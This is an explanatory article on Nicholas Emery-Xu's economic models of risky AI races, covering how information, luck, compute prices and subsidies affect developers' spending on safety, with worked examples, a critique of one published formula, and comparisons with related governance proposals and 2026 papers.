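# Nicholas Emery-Xu's economic models of risky international AI races

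## Emery-Xu's work and the race model it builds on

Nicholas Emery-Xu is an economist who studies innovation and computing. With the political scientist Robert Trager and other coauthors, he has also modelled what happens when rivals race to build a dangerous technology. A developer in such a race can often move faster by putting less effort into safety, but if the technology causes an accident, everyone suffers, including rivals who were careful. Emery-Xu and his coauthors study what raises or lowers this risk, particularly the effects of how much rivals know about each other and how much they pay for computing power.

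### Career and papers

Emery-Xu graduated in economics and Russian from the University of Pennsylvania in 2018. He began a doctorate in political science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2019, added one in economics a year later, and left political science in 2021. Both strands of his AI research go back to summer fellowships listed on his CV. In 2020, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he began trying to measure how inputs such as computing power turn into AI progress. In 2021, at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, he modelled how information affects the risk from arms races. He also worked as Trager's research assistant in 2020 and 2021, when Trager was at UCLA. He has been an affiliate of MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, since 2021, and he held fellowships from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2022 and 2023.

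His tie to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with Oxford roots, is looser. GovAI hosts drafts of his papers, and he spoke in its works-in-progress series in September 2021. Trager has held a post there, but there is no evidence that Emery-Xu has. As of late October 2025, his Bluesky profile described him as a PhD candidate in economics at UCLA. An undated UCLA Economics page lists him without a title among professors and graduate students, so it isn't evidence that he has joined the faculty.

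Emery-Xu, in *Publications*, lists work up to 2025, some of it on cloud computing and Moore's law. Four papers matter most for AI races, and they rest on different kinds of evidence:

- *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023, with Andrew Park and Trager): proofs about a mathematical model of two competing states.
- *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023, with Mckay Jensen and Trager), a working paper in the catalogue entry IDEAS's *Nicholas Emery-Xu*: simulations of how the price of computing power changes spending on safety.
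- *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2024, with Tamay Besiroglu and Neil Thompson): estimates from data of how much AI research depends on computing power.
- *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024, with Richard Jordan and Trager): an argument from historical precedent.

### His view on international governance

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) is the fullest statement of what Emery-Xu thinks governments should do. In it, the three sort the options by who enforces the rules (professions and firms, states, or an international body) and by when the rules apply (during a system's development, as it spreads, or once people use it). They then look for how each option would fail.

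A famous example of scientists governing themselves is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA research. Self-governance works when a field agrees on its aims and its members have more to lose from colleagues' disapproval than to gain from breaking the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that these conditions will hold for a technology that could enrich a firm enormously or shift the balance of power. National standards have the force of law and suit the deployment stage well, since a country that protects its citizens' privacy loses little if its neighbour does not. In a race, though, a country that restrains only itself falls behind, and national standards often exempt national security work.

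The option they call NPT+ is named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers keep the technology, stop it from spreading, agree on norms for its use and compensate everyone else. It has the strongest precedent, because it preserves the leading states' advantage and because tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than inspecting what happens inside them. Members may still arm their friends or lose interest in enforcement, and outsiders will resent their exclusion. More seriously, the arrangement does little to stop members from racing each other. Such racing mattered less with nuclear weapons once each side could retaliate after an attack, since one more warhead then added little. But non-proliferation is not enough if AI developers always stand to gain by taking one more risk.

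Verifiable limits would go further, capping what even the great powers may develop and checking that they comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that they find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They do not count the Biological Weapons Convention, because nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better and the Soviet Union violated the treaty anyway. Their claim depends heavily on its qualifiers, since their own taxonomy gives the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for international verification and their appendix describes its inspections as intrusive. They also worry that caps might hold competitors near parity and so make a race fiercer.

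An international monopoly would put the most advanced development in one shared institution, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. Inspectors would have less to do, because controlling advanced chips might be enough. But the 1946 plan failed, a state could capture the institution, and poorer countries would have reason to distrust it. The last possibility is hegemony by a single actor too far ahead to catch. The authors think this is perhaps not unlikely, and they see no reason to expect restraint from that actor.

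They conclude that NPT+ is the most feasible multilateral regime but that nobody can yet know which regime would be most effective, though the abstract leaves even feasibility open. In the meantime they favour steps that would help under any of them, such as tracking advanced chips and requiring sellers to know their customers. Much of this depends on whether rivals keep gaining from cutting corners. A survey of old treaties cannot settle that question, but the race models address it directly.

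### The vocabulary of race models

The central choice is whether a competitor puts effort into making a technology safer or into making its own victory more likely. This is the safety-performance tradeoff, a term Trager, Emery-Xu and three other coauthors used in the title of a 2022 working paper. A competitor's capability is what it brings to the race before it gives anything up for safety, such as skilled people, money or good ideas. Its performance, which counts towards winning, is its capability minus what it gives up for safety.

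A disaster is an accident with the new technology that harms every competitor, whoever built it. Enmity measures how much a competitor loses when its rival wins safely. When enmity is near zero, the competitor hardly cares who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for the competitor as a disaster.

The predicted outcome in these models is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, because each side may have reason to cut corners even if both would prefer a careful race.

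The competitors' choices also depend on what they know. With no information, no competitor knows any capability, even its own. With private information, each knows only its own capability. With public information, each knows the capabilities of all competitors.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Emery-Xu's work on information builds on a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The Future of Humanity Institute, where Emery-Xu spent a summer seven years later, published it in a short technical report, *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes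 a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity (η in Emery-Xu's later model). The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is 10, teams' capabilities will often differ by several points, while giving up all safety adds only one point. If µ is close to 0, corner-cutting almost entirely determines who wins, and in the only equilibrium teams take no precautions.

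The case of no information is the easiest to work through. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e to the team, because the chance of disaster is the same either way and only the owner of the AI changes. So the gain is εse/µ. The loss comes from the extra danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so the loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

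With private information, a team's safety level s depends on its own capability x. In equilibrium, s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a ceiling of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

With public information, only the gap ∆ between the best team and the runner-up matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to choose s − ∆ to draw level, so winning would be worth s − ∆ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The runner-up stops chasing when these are equal, so the leader can keep a safety level of ∆/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster.

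Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible draws to get the overall chance of disaster. For two teams, their formulas give the following values.

| Enmity and µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lowering enmity or raising µ never makes things worse. µ depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can do much about it, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gives little advantage. They think enmity is easier to reduce, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

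Extra teams usually add danger. They never reduce it when teams have no information or public information, but they can when information is private. In that case, with enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 44% when µ is 2, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% when µ is 6. Only weak teams take risks in this scenario, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues do not see this as a reason to split teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

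The report presents its result on information as surprising, and its abstract states that danger grows the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The body of the report qualifies this claim. Having no information is always safest or tied for safest, but whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and µ. The bottom half of the table shows that at enmity 0.5, public information is safer than private information when µ is 0.5 and more dangerous when µ is 2.

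The algebra suggests why learning its own strength hurts a team. Once teams know their capabilities, the stronger ones use more of their advantage for safety, so performances end up closer together than capabilities. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. With two teams at full enmity and µ no higher than 2, performances span half the range that capabilities do, and each bit of safety given up raises a team's chance of winning by twice as much.

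Armstrong and colleagues give an intuition for why private and public information lead to different risks. Under private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which means that every team drew a low capability. As µ grows, the chance of this shrinks like 1/µⁿ. Under public information, a strong leader will also take risks if a rival is close behind, and the chance of a close race shrinks only like 1/µ. So when capability matters a great deal, public information is more dangerous. This gives some support to the warning by Emery-Xu and colleagues that caps on AI could intensify a race by keeping rivals level, since in this model the leading team takes no precautions when a rival is level with it.

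Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when enmity and µ are low and to keep it private when either is high, though they admit that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. They defend the case in which teams don't know their own capability by noting that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would work. That defense was reasonable in 2013 but is harder to maintain now that rival developers sell their systems and anyone can compare them.

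All of this is deduced from assumptions, without data. Some of the assumptions are there for convenience, such as equal enmity between all teams and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to µ. The assumption that matters most for Emery-Xu's work is that the best performer always wins, however small its margin. Real races involve luck, and in 2023 Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a model that includes it.

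## Proved results on information and risk in a two-state race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) concludes that the earlier warning about information applies only to races in which luck plays little part. In other races, it finds, rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own. Without luck, its results agree with *Racing to the Precipice*. However, the finding that shared knowledge is safer relies on a formula for private information that is inconsistent with the rest of the model, and it does not hold in the paper's main example when one solves the game directly.

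### The model

Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system or a new biological weapon. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, each has a capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s. With η for enmity, state i, racing against state j, expects a payoff of

sᵢ × (chance that i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × (chance that j wins).

The new part is a contest success function, a formula that turns performance into a chance of winning:

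chance that i wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)).

State i's lead is its performance minus state j's, and m is decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 50% of the time when m is 0, 73% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 10. As m goes to infinity, the better performer always wins, and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. They expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because it is then clearer how resources turn into success.

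### How states choose their safety level

With no information, both states choose the same safety level, since neither has any reason to differ:

s = min(1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])).

Here F(c) is the probability that a state's capability plus a random luck term is at most c. The term in square brackets equals 1 when luck has no effect and shrinks towards 0 as luck comes to dominate, which raises safety to its maximum. When luck dominates, cutting safety is just as dangerous but adds very little to the chance of winning.

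With private information, a state again chooses more safety the stronger it is. A strong state is probably ahead already, so it can give up some performance and still expect to win, while a weak one will probably lose unless it reduces safety. Without luck, the equilibrium is s = x/(η + 1), capped at 1.

With public information and no luck, the leader's safety is again min(1, gap/η), and the laggard's is (1 − η) times that. With luck, there is no general formula for the equilibrium, but Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that exactly one exists in pure strategies (without randomising). If the rivals are tied, the payoffs imply that each chooses s = 2/(ηm), capped at 1. With η at 0.9, s is 0 without luck, 0.22 when m is 10 and 0.44 when m is 5.

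### An example without luck

The risks of 0%, 33% and 42% in *Racing to the Precipice* come from the case where η = 1 and μ = 2. With no information, s = 2/2 = 1, so both states choose total safety and the risk of disaster is 0%.

With private information, each state chooses safety s = x/2. The stronger state wins, and its x averages 4/3, because that is the mean of the larger of two independent uniform draws between 0 and 2. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the average risk is 1/3.

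With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap, up to 1. A quarter of races have a gap above 1 and are completely safe. In the others, the risk is 1 minus the gap. A gap of Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, so the total risk is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or about 42%.

Public information makes lopsided races safer and close races more dangerous. For example, a leader with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 if it knows only its own capability. If it also knows that its rival's capability is 0.5, it raises its safety level to 1. If it knows that its rival's capability is 1.7, it cuts its safety level to 0.1. In this example, the drop in safety in the close race is larger than the gain in the lopsided one.

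### What changes when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues state as a proposition that risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness (m) under no information and private information. For public information, they claim only that risk is higher when m is infinite than when m is close to 0. In their simulations of the public-information scenario, risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly once m passes 20. They also state as a proposition that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

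In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. As decisiveness falls, the laggard wins more often, which adds risk because laggards take less care. But cutting corners also does less to improve a state's chance of winning, so both states become more careful.

They argue that the second force is especially strong under public information, where the dangerous races are the close ones, because the odds of winning are then most sensitive to small changes in performance. Once luck reduces that sensitivity, evenly matched states soon become safer again, as the formula for ties shows. Under private information, a weak state never learns that it has no real chance of winning, so it keeps taking risks.

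If this is right, the warning by Armstrong and colleagues about public information applies at one extreme of a wider family of races. In both papers, private information is never safer than none, and enmity adds danger. Armstrong and colleagues had also found public information safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low, and the later paper claims that luck extends this result to bitter rivals. In its main example, public and private information are about equally risky when luck plays no part, at about 49% each.

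### A problem with the private-information formula

For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the equilibrium as

s(x) = min(1, ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η),

where the integral runs from minus infinity to x. Without luck this reduces to x/(η + 1), as it should. With luck, it fails a simple check. Suppose μ is almost 0, so that both states have practically the same capability. Then there is nothing to know, and all three scenarios should give the same answer. At full enmity, no information and public information both give s = 2/m, when that is below 1. The private-information formula gives (2 ln 2)/m, or about 1.39/m.

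The formula seems to count luck as part of the rival's capability, as though the rival knew its luck before choosing its safety level, but in the model as described, luck comes after that choice.

The published formula makes private information look more dangerous than it is. The table gives the risk of disaster in the main example, first from that formula and then from a numerical solution calculated directly from the payoffs and the contest success function. Figures for finite m are approximate.

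| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, direct solution | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| Infinite | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Public information is safer at both finite values of m under the published formula, but private information is safer at both under the direct solution. The reversal might still occur for other values of μ and η, but the main example does not show it. The general claims about private information with luck also need a new proof, although they hold in the table, where risk still rises with decisiveness and having no information is still safest.

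The faulty formula also affects the policy advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness about capabilities in the early stages of a technology, when progress is uncertain, and privacy in the final stages. They also suggest sharing technology or paying transfers to keep weak laggards out of the race. The case for early openness between bitter rivals looks weaker than they suggest. But their point that states take needless risks when they overestimate decisiveness doesn't depend on the formula.

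### When losers, enmity and regimes matter

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. For γ between 0.5 and 1, they find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases.

One reason is that the loser is usually the weaker state, which tends to take less care. The other is that each state has less reason to invest in safety, because part of the benefit now goes to its rival. This second effect matters even when states have no information. In the earlier example, with η at 1 and μ at 2, equilibrium safety becomes γ, so if winner and loser count equally, the risk rises from 0 to 50%. This seems relevant to AI, since a developer that comes second may still have a powerful system to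 test.

In every scenario, greater enmity either makes states less careful or leaves their level of care unchanged. Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would shift the balance of power so far that losing is dangerous. Even bitter enemies would have little reason to cut corners on a somewhat better fighter jet, because it would not shift the balance that far. In simulations with public information, enmity does the most harm when decisiveness is high and the loser's safety also counts. Under those conditions, a race can become almost as dangerous as possible while enmity is still fairly low.

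The last extension lets states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties. They derive that a state that minds disasters less takes less care, and that its rival responds by taking somewhat less care too. A democracy therefore takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy.

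### Fixed choices and fixed information

Each state in the model makes a single choice, with a fixed budget, and cannot stay out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend the fixed budget by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military spending much. They admit that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme, which a model with free entry might explain.

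In an August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues also discussed two restrictive assumptions about safety that the published list of limitations omits. The model assumes that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount, and that states know exactly how much good their safety work will do. If the results of safety research are uncertain, a cautious state may invest less in it, which would make the race more dangerous.

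In the model, both states also know how decisive the race is. In practice they might disagree, and a state that thinks its rival expects a decisive race may cut corners in response. The 2023 article warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level or otherwise transformative AI was still decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected. If developers are now improving on a design they understand, the authors' account of decisiveness would put AI nearer the dangerous end of the range.

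Finally, the states cannot choose what to reveal or spy on each other, which is a serious gap in a model about information. A state that is far ahead may want to prove it so that its rival gives up, while a state that is barely ahead may prefer to hide its position. A rival could take silence as a sign that the race is close, so private information would not stay entirely private, and a rule requiring disclosure might change less than the comparison between scenarios suggests.

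### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Two papers from 2026 change some of these assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race over time in which two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it ends once both have stopped. Each firm keeps earning money from what it has built.

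If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. This limits the danger, though competing firms still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

This logic can fail when news of a stop is delayed. If the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain, though better equilibria may also exist. If the news travels fast enough, and profits and risk meet certain conditions, both firms always stop eventually, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

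Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can also do harm when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. With quick detection, each firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it is tempted to let the other stop first. In one numerical example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational.

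- With an average detection delay above about 2.3 units, rational firms can agree to stop together, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement breaks down and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Below about 0.6 units, it becomes worthwhile for a rational firm to stop first.

So a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, while a large one helps. This monitoring is about whether rivals know each other's conduct, which an agreement to pause requires, whereas the 2023 model covers whether they know each other's strength. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a developer has stopped without revealing how far it had got, and nothing in the 2023 results counts against such inspections.

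### Disasters that are worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, return to a race with a single choice but give states only two options. A state can race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause, with no risk. Their measure of uncertainty about the technology, σ, enters the contest success function as 1/m, so more uncertainty makes the race less decisive.

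In the 2023 model, a state at full enmity values losing and a disaster equally, at 0. Roussel and colleagues also let a disaster be worse than losing, by valuing it at −C, where a safe win is worth 1. For two equally capable states that get nothing from a rival's victory, their formulas give the following thresholds.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Equivalent m | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
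|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the first threshold and pause above the second. In between, each will pause only if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. When capabilities are unequal, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

Uncertainty about the technology therefore makes restraint easier, in line with the 2023 finding that risk falls with decisiveness. The numbers deserve less weight, because Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, which they note are very uncertain. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. Even when both pause, one still wins, with complete safety. A real moratorium would delay or give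 up the prize, so states would probably find it harder to accept than the pause in this model.

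## Simulations of compute prices and spending on safety

A government that can't persuade rivals to pause may still be able to change their compute costs, for instance by subsidising cloud services. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) simulate how developers would respond and find that cheaper compute can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder safety becomes as AI improves. A very large subsidy to one developer reduces the risk, but a modest one can raise it.

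### The model

In the 2023 information model, each competitor starts with a fixed capability. Here, developers buy compute at a price r per unit and divide it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Two production functions turn compute into results:

performance: p = B × Xₚ^β

safety: s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. If β is 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance.

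θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer puts more compute into safety. A high θ therefore means a large safety tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. θ could even be negative if only safe systems performed well in the market, as might happen with self-driving cars.

In this model, s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The probability is s/(1 + s), so an s of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

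A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. One that performs twice as well as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time, so luck matters a good deal. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster costs each developer d. The expected payoff is

(chance of winning with no disaster) − d × (chance of disaster) − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ).

Jensen and colleagues calculate the overall risk in two ways. With independent risks, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of all the developers' chances. For two developers with an s of 4, that is 64%. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is the average of the developers' chances, weighted by how likely each is to win. For the same two developers, that is 80%.

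The model leaves out researchers and data, partly because AI research depends heavily on compute and partly because developers can add compute faster than staff. Experiments support the formula for performance, but there is much less evidence that safety follows a similar one.

The equilibrium has no simple formula, so Jensen and colleagues compute it numerically. Their program starts with a guess at what each developer buys, replaces each guess with that developer's best response to the others' purchases, and repeats until nothing changes. The process usually reaches that point, though it isn't guaranteed to, and when it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium. They accept a claim if it holds at every combination of parameter values they test, so their four claims are unproven patterns from finitely many cases, mostly with two developers.

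### When dearer compute makes AI safer

When identical developers pay the same price for compute, raising that price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues reverse this condition in their introduction, but the version given here matches their formal claim and the algebra.

To see why, suppose each developer doubles both its compute for safety and its compute for performance. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1:

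- At θ = 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of safety by about 0.84. Odds of 4 fall to 3.4, so the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80% to 77%.
- At θ = 0.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by about 1.19. Odds of 4 rise to 4.8, and the chance goes up to 83%.

Higher compute prices have the opposite effect, because developers buy less compute. Developers also change how they divide the compute they buy, which can make the overall effect small. The table shows the equilibrium risk in one example, calculated from the payoffs above. The example assumes independent risks, α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5 and d = 1, and a starting price at which each developer's odds of safety are 11.

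| What the two developers pay | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Both pay double | 15.3% |
| Both pay the starting price | 16.0% |
| Both pay half | 16.6% |
| One pays the starting price, the other half | 16.1% |
| One pays the starting price, the other a tenth | 15.1% |
| One pays the starting price, the other a hundredth | 11.8% |

Doubling the price of compute for both developers lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. If θ were 0.5 and the starting odds were the same, doubling the price would raise the risk from 16.0% to 17.7%.

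A government would therefore need to know θ to tell whether to tax or subsidise compute. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. As a possible case for cheap compute, they cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. But Bai and colleagues studied much weaker systems, and their finding may not hold for AI that can act on its own for long periods.

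### Large and small subsidies

A government could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided that disasters harm developers. Once its rival can barely compete, the favoured developer no longer needs to put most of its effort into performance and can buy a lot of safety cheaply.

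With a smaller discount, the rival stays in the race. If θ is high enough, the favoured developer's extra compute then raises the risk, for the same reason that cheaper compute for everyone does. In the example, halving one developer's price raises the risk slightly, and even a 99% discount leaves it at about 12%.

Jensen concludes in an undated summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, that safety tends to be high when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when rivals are evenly matched. A small lead can be especially bad, because the trailing developer may cut corners on safety to catch up.

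The result on large subsidies also depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed. If developers value better performance for its own sake, or want advanced AI sooner, a dominant developer may keep improving performance even with no close rival. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their claim would not be strictly true in that case.

### Which developer to subsidise

A government that can afford only a modest subsidy has to decide which developers to help. Jensen and colleagues first consider a subsidy that halves the price of compute for one of two developers, which differ only in how productively they turn compute into performance.

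When risks are independent and θ is high, helping the more productive developer is safer than helping the laggard. Both developers are reluctant to spend on safety, and a bigger lead reduces some of the pressure on the leader, while helping the laggard narrows the gap. At the highest values of θ in their example, though, subsidising neither developer is safest.

When θ is low, helping the less productive developer is better because both developers are willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap between them would push the less productive one to neglect it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, that neglect matters less, and helping the more productive developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

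This advice may not carry over to bitter rivals. The model has no enmity, because losing safely is worth 0 whoever wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the states are highly adversarial and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard is willing to gamble on a risky technology, and the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

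Whether a government should help the more cautious developer depends on why that developer is cautious. It may be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while its rival thinks safety is easy. In that case, if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, it is safer to subsidise the cautious developer. If their beliefs are closer together, it can be safer to subsidise the rival. With independent risks, subsidising the cautious developer is not the safer choice even when their beliefs differ greatly, perhaps because a careless loser can still cause a disaster.

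An appendix covers developers that are cautious because a disaster would harm them more. In one example, a disaster harms one developer twice as much as the other, but subsidising the less cautious developer is still safer at every value of θ shown, because the two respond differently to falling behind. If the cautious developer gets the subsidy, its rival spends less on safety to keep up. If the less cautious developer gets it, that developer is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival gives up little safety to compete.

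This result is not general either. When Jensen and colleagues make safety research ten times as productive and performance research half as productive, subsidising the cautious developer becomes the safer choice at high values of θ. They also note that their reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that cares only about safety, since every developer in the model wants to win.

### When safety itself gets cheaper

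Instead of changing the price of compute, a government could fund research that makes AI easier to align. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe study the effects in their 2022 working paper on safety-performance tradeoffs. Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version of their model with Trager and introduced it in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

If a breakthrough makes safety cheaper, a company could keep its system's performance the same and lower its risk, or build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. The second response is risk compensation, as when a cyclist rides faster because of a helmet. Competition makes risk compensation worse, and in the model it can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

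Companies are less likely to respond to cheaper safety by taking more risk when they are close to a performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Extra risk then gains them almost nothing, so cheaper safety makes everyone safer. A small safety breakthrough may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can. More careful companies still have room to take more risk, so with them only a large breakthrough is sure to make things safer.

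Cheaper safety can increase total risk in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It requires a particular formula for who wins and a breakthrough that works at every level of performance. A breakthrough might also help researchers push the boundary outwards, which would bring back some risk compensation.

In the compute-pricing model's example with θ at 1.5, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of disaster from 16.0% to 8.5% if developers didn't change their spending. In equilibrium, they spend about a sixth less on safety and almost two-thirds more on performance, which offsets about 60% of that reduction and leaves the chance of disaster at 13.0%.

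Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a smaller offset in a model of three AI labs, using numbers from an illustrative scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up. For this and larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The offset may be smaller partly because Gan's labs can't cut the share of compute they devote to safety. In both examples cheaper safety still helps, but by less than if developers didn't respond.

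### Whether a dominant developer is safer

The results on large subsidies suggest that one dominant developer is safer than two close rivals, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about larger numbers of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely.

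Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can improve safety when the number of firms is below the critical number and reduces it when the number is above.

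The case for competition comes from an earlier model by Polborn, one of the three coauthors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also finds that a single developer is safer than two, but that adding more developers after that makes each of them less reckless. This is because a small edge is less likely to decide who wins when more developers are racing. With N equally strong developers, the gain from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 1/4 with two developers, 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four.

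Polborn presents two competitors as the worst case, but his formula implies this only if the most reckless player values winning less than avoiding a disaster. If winning is worth three times as much as avoiding a disaster, three competitors are more dangerous than two.

The disagreement comes mainly from two assumptions. Polborn assumes that the most reckless player alone determines the risk, so an extra player who behaves like the rest adds no danger. If the risks are independent, a third developer with safety odds of 11 would lower the chance of avoiding a disaster from 84% to 77%, even if nobody changed their behaviour. Polborn also assumes that the only downside of restraint is a weaker technology. In the 2026 model, safety uses resources that a firm could put into speed, and the number of firms affects how they divide their resources between the two.

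Gan's calculations show how much the first assumption matters. If extra labs add no danger of their own, each lab races harder as their number grows, and the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each lab does add its own danger, more labs may mean that each races less hard, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Polborn's result therefore seems a weak reason to want more developers, particularly if each could cause a disaster alone.

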